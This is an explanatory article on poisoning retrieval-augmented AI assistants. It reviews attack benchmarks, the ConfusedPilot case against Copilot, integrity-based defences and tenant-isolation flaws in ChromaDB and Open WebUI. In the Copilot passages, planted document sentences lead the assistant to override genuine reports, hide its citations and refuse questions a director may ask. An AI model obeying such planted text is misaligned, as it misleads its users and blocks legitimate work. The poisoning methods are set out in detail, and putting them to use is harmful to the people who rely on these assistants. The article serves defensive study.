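| Collection | Attack | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |
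| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS-MARCO | CorruptRAG | 96% | 66% | 44% |

Adding five accurate documents cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%, although its texts still filled an average of 2.4 of the five retrieval slots. CorruptRAG filled only 2.0 slots but succeeded on 50% of questions. Poisoned text must be retrieved to work, but its wording also matters a great deal when correct answers are retrieved alongside it.

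The benchmark probably overstates how much honest coverage helps. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts to support the correct answers, and each one began with the target question, a trick PoisonedRAG also uses. Few manuals are written that way. An operator who knows which questions matter could write a page of questions and answers in this form, but maintaining thirty such pages per question would be a lot of work.

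PoisonedRAG's 62% success rate on the original Natural Questions corpus is also well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. The search still found the planted texts, but they were less effective at changing the answer once retrieved. The benchmark used GPT-4o-mini to write the poison, and using GPT-4.1 instead raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. An attacker can also choose the more effective model, so the lower figure is not very reassuring.

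Checking for unnatural text and rewording the user's question, two of the defences, did almost nothing against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. RobustRAG, which asks the model about each retrieved text separately before combining the answers, halved the attack's success rate to 31%. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model answers, reduced it to 5%, but only 68% of answers were then correct, compared with 82% for the undefended system without an attack. Adding 30 honest texts did about as well against the attack and left 89% of answers correct.

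The benchmark also covers newer models than the original experiment. Across ten models from 2024 and 2025, PoisonedRAG's success rate on the Natural Questions targets ranged from 54% with GPT-4o to 76% with a Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 65% of planted instructions, while the other models followed 83% to 94%. Its advantage against PoisonedRAG's false statements was small, with the attack succeeding on 56% of targets. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text apparently doesn't help it recognize false statements there.

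### One document per question

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the paper that introduced CorruptRAG, restricts the attacker to one text per question. That text fills only one place in the prompt, so the attack works only if the model favors it over honest passages that contradict it. The attacker can mention the correct answer in the text and explain it away. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) notes that several attacks phrase their poison as a correction or an update, which makes it look like a legitimate restatement of the facts. In the help assistant's corpus, such a text might be a comment saying that the reset address changed last month. Real addresses do change, and a good assistant should prefer the new one.

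*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a short story. Each poisoned document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. In the paper's example, the document claims that film archives discovered that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Willoughby in *Sense and Sensibility*. With one document per question, the attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions across three collections and four models, compared with 22% to 46% for PoisonedRAG under the same limit. On Natural Questions, the ToxicRAG documents ranked first less often than PoisonedRAG's did, so their advantage came from their content.

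These figures come from very small corpora. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 honest passages and added 100 poisoned documents, one for each target question, so nearly half the index was poison. A document meant to poison one question could then appear in the results for another, taking a place that an honest passage might have filled in a full corpus. MS-MARCO, with 9,139 honest passages, had the lowest attack success rates, 61% to 63%. Each result also comes from a single run on a small model, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that one well-written document can outweigh an honest one, but it doesn't establish how often such a document would be retrieved from among millions.

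### Two documents that seem harmless

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on the full corpora. The attack splits a false claim between two documents, neither of which states it, and leaves the model to infer it. The split is partly a way to get past filters that inspect documents one at a time.

The search returned ten texts, at most two of them planted. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack succeeded on 88% of the targets from Natural Questions, 90% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO. With Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning, a 2025 model built to reason before answering, it succeeded on 82% to 88%. PoisonedRAG, also limited to two planted texts, succeeded on 32% to 76% with Gemini.

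The attacker in this experiment can also ask the target system questions and revise the documents after seeing its answers, up to 25 times per question. Without those revisions, the success rate on Gemini fell to between 22% and 65%. An attacker who can write to a corpus but can't use the assistant would be closer to these lower rates.

A stronger model may be no safer against this kind of attack. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded only 46% of the time with Llama-2-7B, and the researchers suggest that small models often fail to connect the two documents. The models differ in more than size, so this comparison can't show that reasoning ability is the cause, but it is a reason to doubt that better reasoning alone will solve the problem.

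### What if the attacker can't guess the question?

So far the attacker has known the question in advance, but the exact wording doesn't matter much. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question after planting the texts, and PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 79% to 93% of the new versions. Differently worded questions, such as "How do I reset my password?" and "I forgot my login, what now?", can retrieve much the same chunks.

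Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 questions that differed in meaning from the ones they had targeted. The retriever returned poisoned texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An attacker who wants to mislead people on many subjects therefore needs many texts. Targeting 200 questions would take 1,000 texts at five per question, or 200 at one per question.

In the benchmark's multi-turn test, the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue before searching, which made poison written for the original question harder to retrieve. A help assistant that asks the user a few questions first may therefore get some unintended protection.

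In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested PoisonedRAG texts on questions about the attacker's topic that the attacker had not prepared for. The texts appeared in the results for 90.8% of these questions when the corpus had 10,000 documents, but only 9.6% when it had 100,000.

The same arithmetic explains both this result and the earlier, seemingly conflicting finding that corpus size hardly matters. A text that begins with the user's exact question outranks nearly everything, so h stays close to zero even among 21 million passages. When the attacker didn't foresee the question, the text is one of many documents on the subject, and a larger corpus has more honest documents that match the question better.

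Chen and colleagues then designed an attack for this harder case. The attacker tries to make the assistant recommend a chosen product or method whenever somebody asks for advice on a topic, rather than give a wrong answer to a factual question. The attacker plants 40 or 60 documents per topic. Most cover different parts of the topic, and a few broader ones connect them. An HNSW search follows links between neighbours, so once it reaches one planted document, it is more likely to reach the others.

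The tests covered eight topics in health, lifestyle, personal finance and household safety, with 5,000 unseen questions on each. One setup used a Wikipedia corpus of two million documents, with 60 planted documents per topic and Llama 3.1-8B answering. Retrieval returned at least one planted document for 74% of the questions. When it did, the model made the recommendation 42% of the time. Together, these rates give an overall success rate of 31%. With Qwen3-30B, a larger model, the overall rate was 28%. PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same goal, almost never succeeded.

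The 31% success rate is far below the rates for known questions, but this attack needs only 60 texts, while the PoisonedRAG method would need 25,000 to cover 5,000 questions. Having many honest documents on the topic again made the attack harder. In a corpus of two million company filings, which contain a great deal about finance, the same 60 documents succeeded on only 18% of the questions. Advice may also be easier to distort than facts, since a question about which product to choose often has no single correct answer that would appear across honest documents.

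Company documents might behave differently from all these collections. A long manual may contain many genuine chunks on one subject for the search to find, or it may mention the crucial fact only once. *MIRAGE* (2025) criticises Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO for their short, fact-centred texts and instead uses biomedical papers, financial reports and accounts of recent events. It also describes an attack that doesn't need the user's question.

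### Which writers can meet the conditions?

An employee who can edit the help assistant's wiki is in the strongest position to change the assistant's answers. Employees know what their colleagues ask and can see which subjects the manuals cover badly. They can also add as many pages as they like and check whether a new page has changed an answer by asking the assistant.

Staff at a client company have most of the same advantages. They can file tickets, and because they use the assistant, they know the common questions and can test the results.

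A stranger who emails the support address usually can't query the assistant, but the black-box attacker in PoisonedRAG couldn't either. The stranger only has to predict a question and its subject, and people will certainly ask a help assistant about passwords, invoices and refunds. Five emails could become five tickets. A limit on tickets per sender would hinder an attack that needs five texts, but not one that needs a single text.

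Some routes, such as web server logs, are less suitable for an attacker. A visitor controls only part of a log line, and the surrounding lines will probably make the chunk's embedding less similar to that of an ordinary support question. The retriever is more likely to return the visitor's text when an engineer asks about the log itself.

Attackers can also choose questions that few legitimate documents answer. A manual page and several wiki pages might answer the password question. There may be no documents about a new product or an unusual error message, so the first person to file a ticket about it could supply the only answer in the corpus.

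## Why do read permissions not stop an insider from misleading colleagues?

Suppose every chunk in a firm's index has an accurate ACL, and the search leaves out whatever the person asking isn't allowed to see. An employee then creates a wiki page with the wrong address for password resets and makes it visible to the whole company. When a colleague asks the help assistant about passwords, the read filter correctly lets the page into the prompt because the colleague is allowed to see it, and the colleague gets the wrong address.

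A read filter checks whether a user may see a document, but it doesn't check whether the user should believe the document's author on that subject, which is what matters in poisoning. An ACL may also record who can change a document, but an insider can add a new page of false information without changing the official manual. The insider decides who can read the new page, and so controls the permission that could keep it from colleagues.

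Tests of access control can leave out this second matter. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses language models to enforce employees' roles in RAG. Companies rarely share their documents with researchers, so the test corpus was 603 descriptions of spells from Dungeons & Dragons, each open only to certain kinds of character. The system should have blocked 261 of the 389 test questions. Its best version made the right decision 85% of the time, against 91% for a conventional filter that matched roles to labels. Both scores measure only whether access was correctly allowed or blocked. ARBITER also includes a fact checker, but it compares the answer with the retrieved text, so a false spell description would pass as long as the answer repeated it accurately.

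### Secrecy rules and integrity rules

Confidentiality rules limit who can learn something, and integrity rules limit who can alter or influence it. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) illustrates the difference with a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs use the database, and military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency. Nearly everyone should therefore be able to read it but hardly anyone should be able to change it, and a single security label can't express both requirements.

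Biba's solution was a second set of labels, called integrity levels. A document's secrecy level depends on the damage that disclosure would do, and its integrity level on the damage that sabotage would do. If s is a person or program and o is a document, the basic rules are:

- Secrecy: s may read o only if secrecy(o) ≤ secrecy(s).
- Integrity: s may read o only if integrity(s) ≤ integrity(o).
- Integrity: s may change o only if integrity(o) ≤ integrity(s).

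The first reading rule stops a clerk from reading top-secret files. The second works in the opposite direction and stops a highly trusted program from reading unreliable files, because the program may act on what it reads.

An integrity level also includes a set of compartments for different fields, such as logistics or budget control, so a firm can trust people on some matters and not on others. For example, the firm could treat a payroll clerk's page as reliable on pay dates but not on server settings.

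Biba gave integrity levels to users and programs. For an assistant, it makes more sense to give them to tasks, since the same assistant answers questions about parking and about payments. The assistant may then rely on a source only if the source's level is at least as high as the task requires. For example, if the firm gives tickets level 1, wiki pages level 2 and official documents level 3, and password questions require level 3, the assistant may use only the official documents to answer them.

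| Chunk | May this employee read it? | Is it trusted enough for a password question? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual: resetting a password | Yes | Yes |
| Wiki page with the wrong address | Yes | No |
| Ticket with the wrong address | Yes | No |
| Security team's notes on administrator passwords | No | Yes |

A read filter removes only the security team's notes. Adding the integrity rule also removes the wiki page and the ticket, which leaves the manual. A question about parking might need only level 1, so the assistant could use every chunk the employee may read.

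None of this guarantees that the manual is correct. MITRE's report defines integrity as keeping to a standard that somebody has set, whether or not the standard is good. One of the three administrators could still make a mistake in the manual or lie in it. But the rule would cut the number of people who can mislead the firm about passwords from all 200 employees, plus anyone else who can file a ticket, to the few who write official documents.

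Biba's report assumes that someone the military trusts not to disclose information is unlikely to alter it maliciously, and so gives people similar levels for secrecy and integrity. This assumption suits companies less well. They usually let people read sales figures because they need them for their work, not because anyone has judged them to be reliable sources of sales figures.

### The confused deputy

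The assistant also acts for one person while reading text from many others. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an early case of this difficulty at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare provided a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write there. The same directory held the company's billing file.

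Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler could write to that directory. The compiler had permission, so it overwrote the billing information. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which it was using for each job.

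Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference to a file that also carries the permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

A RAG assistant can become a confused deputy in much the same way. It searches with the permissions of the employee who asked, but other people wrote most of the text in its prompt, and the model receives everything as one string. GeminiJack followed Hardy's pattern closely, because an outsider used text to exploit a company's permission to read its own files. An insider who plants a false report relies instead on the assistant to choose what colleagues see, and on their trust in it. The insider can do this without borrowing anyone's read permissions.

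Capabilities would therefore protect better against theft than against false reports. The assistant in the password example was allowed to read the false page on the colleague's behalf. To keep that page out of the answer, the colleague would have to give the assistant particular documents and tell it to answer only from those, but picking the right documents is much of the work that the search was supposed to do.

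### What an ordinary employee could do in 2024

RoyChowdhury and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin presented the ConfusedPilot attack at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in 2024. They chose the name because the attack turned Microsoft's Copilot into a confused deputy. In their hypothetical example, a saleswoman with no special rights saved a document in SharePoint and shared it with colleagues. Copilot for Microsoft 365 then used that document to answer a director's question.

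Her first attempt failed because Copilot also showed the genuine report. She fixed this by adding a sentence to her report saying that it overrode all others, which worked at the beginning, middle or end of the document. Copilot still linked to the fake report and named her as its author, so a suspicious director could have checked.

She then added a request not to cite the document, for privacy reasons. Copilot repeated the false figures without a link. The director could refuse to believe any answer without a source, but would then also reject accurate ones.

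After a further sentence marked the contents as confidential and not to be shared, Copilot refused to answer any questions about the sales, although the director had permission to read the genuine report. The fake confidentiality notice overrode the real permissions in SharePoint. An employee could use this to keep a subject out of Copilot's answers without inventing any figures.

The researchers also timed the attacks by asking Copilot the same question until its answer changed. The table shows how long Copilot took to start ignoring the genuine documents after the malicious ones were added.

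| Genuine documents on the subject | Delay when malicious documents equalled 1% of that number | Delay when they equalled 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 200 | 123 seconds | 203 seconds |
| 300 | 202 seconds | 267 seconds |
| 400 | 291 seconds | 305 seconds |
| 500 | 336 seconds | 406 seconds |

With 100 genuine documents, a single malicious one changed the answer in 74 seconds. The longest delay in the table was under seven minutes, with 50 malicious documents among 500 genuine ones. The researchers attribute the longer delays to the extra documents Copilot had to index and retrieve. Planting ten times as many malicious documents never sped up the attack and slowed it by as much as 80 seconds.

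Removing the citations took between 213 and 687 seconds, and making Copilot refuse took between 284 and 712 seconds. Both were much faster when the attacker had already suppressed the genuine documents, taking 38 to 107 seconds and 57 to 138 seconds respectively. These figures measure how soon an attack took effect, not how often it would succeed. They suggest that a reviewer who checked new files once a day would have been too late to prevent the first false answers.

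### When the attacker could read only half the files

Another test varied the attacker's own permissions. The attacker could read either all 500 genuine documents on the subject or only 250. With the restricted access and five malicious documents, Copilot took 587 seconds to start ignoring the genuine ones, up from 336 with full access. With 50 malicious documents, the delay rose from 406 to 615 seconds. The citation and refusal attacks also took longer, but they still worked.

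This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to read all the documents that the false one will displace. The evidence that restricting an attacker's access slows the attack is weaker, because the researchers give only one time for each arrangement, don't say how much it varied, and don't explain why the saleswoman's reading rights should affect how quickly the director's answer changes.

The test also leaves out the most important read permission, the director's permission to read the fake report. If the director had lacked that permission, a working filter would have kept the report out of the director's answer. Read permissions can therefore limit the damage, since a page that only three people can open can directly mislead only those three. But the saleswoman chose to share her report with the director, and companies generally want staff to be able to send reports to their managers.

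In their FAQ, RoyChowdhury and colleagues mainly blame companies that set up access control and data security badly. They recommend segmenting data but warn that a perfect access hierarchy is very hard to create. Segmentation would help if the saleswoman didn't need to write about jackets for her job, but if sales reports were part of her job, her access would be correct and the attack would still work.

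### How a false answer becomes a trusted document

The director might put the false sales figures into a plan that Copilot later retrieves for other employees, just as the support agent saves a wrong reset address to the wiki. The saleswoman could then delete her report to hide her part. If Copilot had not cited the report, the director might not know where the figures came from.

The researchers call this a cascade. They confirmed that two of their attacks could work in sequence. An attacker could suppress the genuine report and then delete the fake one, which Copilot kept using for a short time. They also describe a longer chain in which false figures could spread through a company from document to document, but they did not measure how often this would happen.

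Biba's rules would stop each step of such a chain from making a claim look more reliable. Suppose a person s₁ reads document o₁ and uses it to write document o₂. The reading rule requires integrity(s₁) ≤ integrity(o₁), and the writing rule requires integrity(o₂) ≤ integrity(s₁). Together they give:

integrity(o₂) ≤ integrity(s₁) ≤ integrity(o₁)

The same holds when a second person reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on, so the last document can't have a higher level than the first. In a company without such a rule, the false figures from a saleswoman's memo can end up in a director's plan, where they look more authoritative.

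### What has Microsoft changed?

Microsoft contacted the team after the DEF CON presentation, according to a 2024 article by Claude Mandy of Symmetry Systems, whose chief executive supervised the research. Copilot has since changed a lot, so the 2024 results don't show how often the same documents would work today. Many of the newer defences look for injected instructions. Microsoft's documentation describes classifiers that detect and block these instructions at several points in Copilot. In 2025, Microsoft also announced Spotlighting, a feature for developers that helps a model distinguish trusted from untrusted input. According to a Microsoft product post, the company's Defender security software can now alert administrators to injection attempts from an infected SharePoint file when the user or session looks risky.

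If these defences detect the sentence that overrides other documents, the answer will include both reports, as in the saleswoman's failed first attempt, and the director will see the contradiction. This helps less when no genuine report exists, or when the fake one is written as a correction, as the CorruptRAG texts are.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a different kind of rule, introduced that year, that stops Copilot from using email from outside the company, including messages that have already arrived. The rule goes by where a message came from instead of what it contains, so it is a simple integrity rule with two levels, inside and outside. It would keep out a stranger's email but not the saleswoman's, because she is inside the company.

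Administrators can also limit which SharePoint sites Copilot searches. When Microsoft introduced Restricted SharePoint Search in 2024, the blog Office 365 for IT Pros explained that it restricted Copilot to a chosen list of 100 sites while companies sorted out their permissions. But Copilot could still use files that somebody had shared with the user. This exception makes sense for a feature meant to prevent the exposure of private documents, but it leaves open the route that the saleswoman used.

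Microsoft advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to contain its effects. Microsoft (2025) lists some ways to do this, including asking for the user's consent and blocking known methods of sending data out. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red about a 2026 test of Copilot, also recommends limiting what an AI agent can do, because injection has no deterministic fix. These limits help against theft and unwanted actions, but a false answer can do harm as soon as an employee believes it, even if the assistant takes no further action.

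Some newer tests of Copilot have also focused on data theft. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* describes SearchLeak, an attack from the security company Varonis that hid instructions in a link. Clicking the link could expose emails, meeting notes and SharePoint documents. Microsoft has blocked this attack, but neither the attack nor the fix shows whether Copilot would still give a director false sales figures.

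### What would an integrity rule cost?

But open sharing is what makes these assistants useful. Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot's RAG System* calls access to a company's knowledge Copilot's "real superpower". Microsoft acknowledges a "fundamental trade-off" because the documents that make an assistant useful can also carry attacks. Most employees are honest, and 200 of them know far more than the three administrators who write the manuals. On the morning of an outage, the best description of the problem may be in a ticket.

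In The Stack's *Microsoft's RAG Copilot can be tricked into leaking enterprise secrets, researchers claim*, David Sancho of Trend Micro recommends a closed collection to which internal users can't freely add text. He also suggests that, ideally, every user should be able to read everything in it. A read filter would then be unnecessary because there would be nothing to hide, but a false page that got into the collection could mislead everyone, so the two recommendations need to go together.

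How many answers the firm loses depends on how widely it applies the rule. Suppose the help assistant receives 1,000 questions a month, of which the manuals answer 600 and only wiki pages or tickets answer the other 400. If every answer had to come from a manual, the firm would lose those 400 answers. If the rule covered only the 100 questions about passwords and payments, and the manuals answered 90 of these, the firm would lose ten answers, but the other 900 questions would be as exposed to poisoning as before.

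Somebody would have to decide which tasks are sensitive, and the assistant would have to recognise them. Someone who writes "I'm locked out, who do I email?" doesn't mention a password, so the assistant might treat it as an ordinary question and still use the poisoned wiki page.

MITRE's report also describes less restrictive rules. Under a low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least reliable thing it has read. It can then change only things at that level or below. A help assistant that had read a ticket could still answer the question, but it couldn't edit the manual. The firm could also show the lower level beside the answer and assign that level to any document the assistant created from the ticket.

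The report calls this policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs to change, and only a restart restores its level. This is less of a problem for a chat assistant, which can start a new conversation. The warning labels are more likely to cause trouble, because if most searches return at least one ticket, most answers will have the lowest level, and employees will probably learn to ignore the labels.

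Biba's ring policy restricts direct changes but lets programs read anything, so each program must check whether what it reads is reliable. The help assistant now works in a similar way. Only administrators can edit the manuals, but the model receives manuals, wiki pages and tickets together and has to separate reliable text from unreliable text. Relying on the model for this is risky, because in PoisonedRAG's experiments a single false text among five changed about half of the answers.

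A firm could recover some of the lost answers by letting reviewers promote good wiki pages to a higher level. Andrew Bolster of the software company Synopsys proposes something similar in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot could have serious vulnerabilities after researchers reveal data leak issues*. Bolster wants internal knowledge bases to record where information came from and whether somebody has approved it for the assistant, much as companies already approve their public documents. Reviewers need time, though, and until they approve a new page, the assistant must either give no answer or rely on an older page. An employee who gets no answer will probably ask a colleague, who may look it up on the same wiki.

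## How does the separation of tenants in a shared index fail?

The saleswoman and the director worked for the same company, but the help assistant's clients are separate companies, such as a bakery chain and a law firm, with no reason to see each other's tickets. Keeping their data apart should be easier than deciding which colleague to believe, because the software only has to label every chunk with the right tenant and check that label on every read and write. Security advisories from 2026 describe several popular products that left out one of these checks.

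### Three ways to keep tenants apart

The firm could give every client a separate database with its own password. The password enforces the separation, since software signed in with the law firm's password can't open the bakery's database. This design costs the most. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that duplicating the whole system for each tenant makes costs rise with the number of tenants instead of with use. Even a client that files three tickets a year would need its own database.

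*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports a test of three simulated tenants with physically isolated systems, in which no malicious prompt extracted another tenant's data. It also covers leaks through stolen database credentials and shared logs, which physical isolation doesn't rule out.

A cheaper design uses one database and gives each tenant its own collection or namespace, a named section that the software searches separately. *Multi-Tenancy in Vector Databases*, a guide from the vector database vendor Pinecone, recommends one namespace per tenant in most cases. Each search covers less data, and when a tenant leaves, the operator can delete its namespace. The main drawback is that one query can't search several tenants' documents. A service with more tenants than one index allows also needs a table showing where each tenant's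 namespace is. The separation depends on the name in each request, so an error in that table could send the law firm's searches and new documents to the bakery's namespace.

In the third design, all tenants share one index and every chunk has a tenant label. The software has to attach the right label during ingestion and filter by it in every search. Pinecone suggests this design for companies that sometimes need to search across tenants, but notes that the tenants then share computing power and storage, and that the operator can't track each tenant's costs.

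A shared index can save a lot of memory. *Curator* (2024) gives an example in which five tenants can all read the same embedding. If each tenant has its own HNSW index with 10 links per embedding, the system stores 50 links and five copies of the embedding, while a shared index would store 10 links and one copy. If 50 clients of the help assistant all used the same 10,000 chunks from the manuals, separate indexes would hold 500,000 copies in total. A ticket belongs to only one client, so separating the tickets adds no copies. The firm could therefore put the manuals in a shared collection and each client's tickets in a separate one, but it would then have to search two collections for every question.

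*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security research on the Model Context Protocol, repeats OWASP's warning that mixing data with different access restrictions in one index can cause leaks. It also summarises Amazon's advice to use separate indexes or namespace filters.

### A missing read filter and a missing write check

Suppose the ticket with the wrong reset address belongs to the bakery, and a programming mistake removes the tenant filter from searches of the shared index. An employee of the law firm who asks how to reset a password may then get an answer based on that ticket. The answer reveals the bakery's text and gives the employee a wrong address, so "data leak" describes only the harm to the bakery.

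An attacker can exploit a missing read filter without breaking into anything, because any client may file tickets under its own name and, with no filter, those tickets can reach every other client's staff.

A missing write check is more serious. It lets an outsider add a chunk to the law firm's collection or overwrite an existing one. The chunk then carries the firm's label, so even a perfect read filter will serve it to the firm's staff, as it would their own tickets.

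Arceo and Narsing's condition for secure retrieval helps to show the difference. A system may return document d to user u for question q only if both of these hold:

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the minimum relevance, and P is the access policy. In an index with tenant labels, P might permit access whenever tenant(d) = tenant(u). A missing read filter removes this condition. A missing write check leaves it in place but lets the attacker choose tenant(d) or change the text of a document whose label is already correct.

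| | Missing read filter | Missing write check |
|---|---|---|
| Where the false text is | The attacker's own collection | The victim's collection |
| Tenant label on the text | The attacker's | The victim's |
| Would a correct read filter stop it? | Yes | No |
| What happens after a fix? | The text stops reaching other tenants | The text stays until somebody finds and removes it |

The last row matters for cleaning up after an attack. Restoring a read filter protects every tenant from the next search onwards. Adding a write check prevents new attacks, but the operator still has to work out which existing chunks are false.

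### The ChromaDB flaws

ChromaDB is an open-source vector database, which stores and searches embeddings. The pepy.tech page *chromadb* lists about 217 million downloads, although that includes automated ones. On 12 June 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer published four advisories about how ChromaDB separates tenants. The advisories credit HiddenLayer researcher Esteban Tonglet.

| Identifier | Flaw | Affected versions |
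|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45830 | Looking up a collection by its identifier skips the tenant check, in the Python code | 0.4.17 onwards |
| CVE-2026-8828 | The same flaw in the Rust code | 1.0.0 onwards |
| CVE-2026-45831 | The role system checks the permission but not which tenant it applies to | 0.5.0 onwards |
| CVE-2026-45832 | The old interface passes no tenant to the permission check | 0.5.0 onwards |

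HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) describes an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) in ChromaDB, a flaw that lets people reach an item they have no right to by supplying its identifier. ChromaDB can filter by tenant and database when a program looks up a collection by name, but it skips that filter when the program supplies the collection's UUID, a long identifier meant to be unique.

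A comment in the code gives the reason: "we can uniquely identify the collection so we don't need to filter databases". A UUID does identify one collection, but supplying it doesn't show that the caller is allowed to use that collection.

Adding, reading, searching, updating and deleting data all rely on this lookup. An attacker needs a valid login and the UUID of the victim's collection. With those, someone at the bakery could use this one flaw to read the law firm's tickets or add a false one. Separate collections don't protect tenants if the server doesn't check who may open each one.

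HiddenLayer's second advisory under the same title reports the flaw in ChromaDB's Rust code, including the part that serves the hosted service, Chroma Cloud. The query there excludes deleted collections but doesn't check who owns the remaining ones. The advisory bases this on the source code and doesn't describe an attack on the live service, which might have other checks in front of the database.

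HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) describes a different flaw, in ChromaDB's only built-in system for role-based access control (RBAC). The system gives each user a list of permitted actions, such as reading or adding records. Each request specifies a tenant, database and collection, but the system checks only whether the action is on the user's list. An administrator who means to let someone write only to the law firm's collections therefore lets them write to every tenant's. According to a comment in the code, the system doesn't support permissions for particular resources. But all the official documentation examples use it, so an administrator could follow the documentation and still have no separation between tenants.

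A better role system wouldn't solve the problem either. According to HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026), ChromaDB's old V1 interface passes an empty value for the tenant and database whenever a request concerns a collection, so a role system would have no tenant to check. Operators also can't turn V1 off.

Fixing only one or two of these flaws would still leave tenants exposed. Suppose an operator blocked V1 and installed a role system that checked tenants. Someone at the bakery could send a request that named the bakery as the tenant but gave the UUID of the law firm's collection. The role system would approve the request because that person has permission to write to the bakery's data, and the lookup would then open the law firm's collection. To prevent this, the role system would need its own record of which tenant owns each collection.

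### Who was exposed, and has Chroma fixed the flaws?

The need for a login and a UUID rules out many attackers. In the help assistant, the firm's server might hold the only ChromaDB login and look up each client's UUID in its records. The clients' staff would then have no direct way to name another client's collection. The danger is greater when tenants can sign in to the database themselves. An attacker may also find UUIDs through another flaw. For example, if an attacker's ChromaDB role lets them list collections, the missing tenant check could presumably let them list another tenant's.

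Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, an advisory about the old interface, states that the company's AI products include a vulnerable version of ChromaDB but don't run the affected Python server by default. Its AutoRAG product uses other vector stores, and another product uses ChromaDB only as a library inside its own program. So not all of the 217 million downloads are vulnerable servers. Red Hat also notes that the flaw gives no access to people without a login and doesn't let an attacker run code.

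Red Hat recommends a firewall that accepts connections only from trusted clients. This could protect a database that only the help assistant's server needs to reach, but it wouldn't separate tenants who all have a legitimate reason to connect.

HiddenLayer first reported its findings to Chroma, the company behind the database, on 17 February 2026. It wrote to other Chroma email addresses on 24 February, asked the information-sharing group IT-ISAC for help on 5 March, and tried all these channels and social media one last time on 16 April. Its timeline records no response from Chroma. On 18 May it disclosed a separate flaw that could let attackers take over a ChromaDB server, and the four tenant advisories followed in June. SecurityWeek reported that an independent researcher had told Chroma about the takeover flaw in November 2025 and also received no reply.

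HiddenLayer's May disclosure, *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, advised operators to run the Rust version and restrict network access until Chroma released a fix. The June advisories showed that the Rust version had the same lookup flaw as the Python one. Following the May advice would have made operators safer from a takeover, but switching to Rust wouldn't have kept their tenants apart.

OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists no fix for the lookup flaw and was last changed on 28 October. It gives 1.5.9 as the last affected version, but later versions may also be affected. Version 1.5.9 came out on 5 May, before HiddenLayer published the flaw, and may have been the newest version when someone added it to the entry. Another field in the entry sets no upper limit on the affected versions. Operators who install a newer version should test whether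 one tenant can still open another's collection.

These records show no sign that anyone used the flaws in a real attack. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-8828 (GCVE-0-2026-8828)* (2026), from Luxembourg's computer security centre, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation. CISA made that assessment on the day of publication, so it provides little evidence about later attacks.

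### Missing write checks in Open WebUI

Open WebUI gives an organisation's users a chat interface for language models and lets them share document collections called knowledge bases. Its 2026 flaws affected users and teams within one installation, who are not necessarily separate customers, but the same missing checks would also break the separation between customers.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2742* (2026) gives the clearest example of a missing write check that leads to poisoning. A user with read-only access to a shared knowledge base could list its files and get their UUIDs. The user could then send new text for any of those files to an interface that replaced the contents without checking who owned the file. The programmers seem to have intended the function behind this interface for internal use, after another function had checked the user's permissions, but any signed-in user could also call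 it directly.

The advisory demonstrates the flaw in version 0.8.3 by replacing a file's contents with text that includes a unique marker. When a different user asks about the document, the marker appears in the model's answer. This shows that an unauthorised write can reach another user's answer, but it doesn't measure how often a believable false statement would succeed. The file's owner would get no notice of the change, and Open WebUI kept no record that an unauthorised person had made it. Version 0.8.6 fixed the flaw.

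Another route into the same knowledge bases remained open. Tenable's *Open WebUI Multiple Vulnerabilities* explains that the check on collections covered only names starting with "user-memory-" or "file-", so it missed knowledge bases, which had plain UUIDs as names. The main interface refused a user without permission, but the retrieval interface returned text from the same private knowledge base. Someone who knew the UUID could also add text, including text from web pages and YouTube. Tenable reported this on 26 March, and version 0.9.5 fixed it in May.

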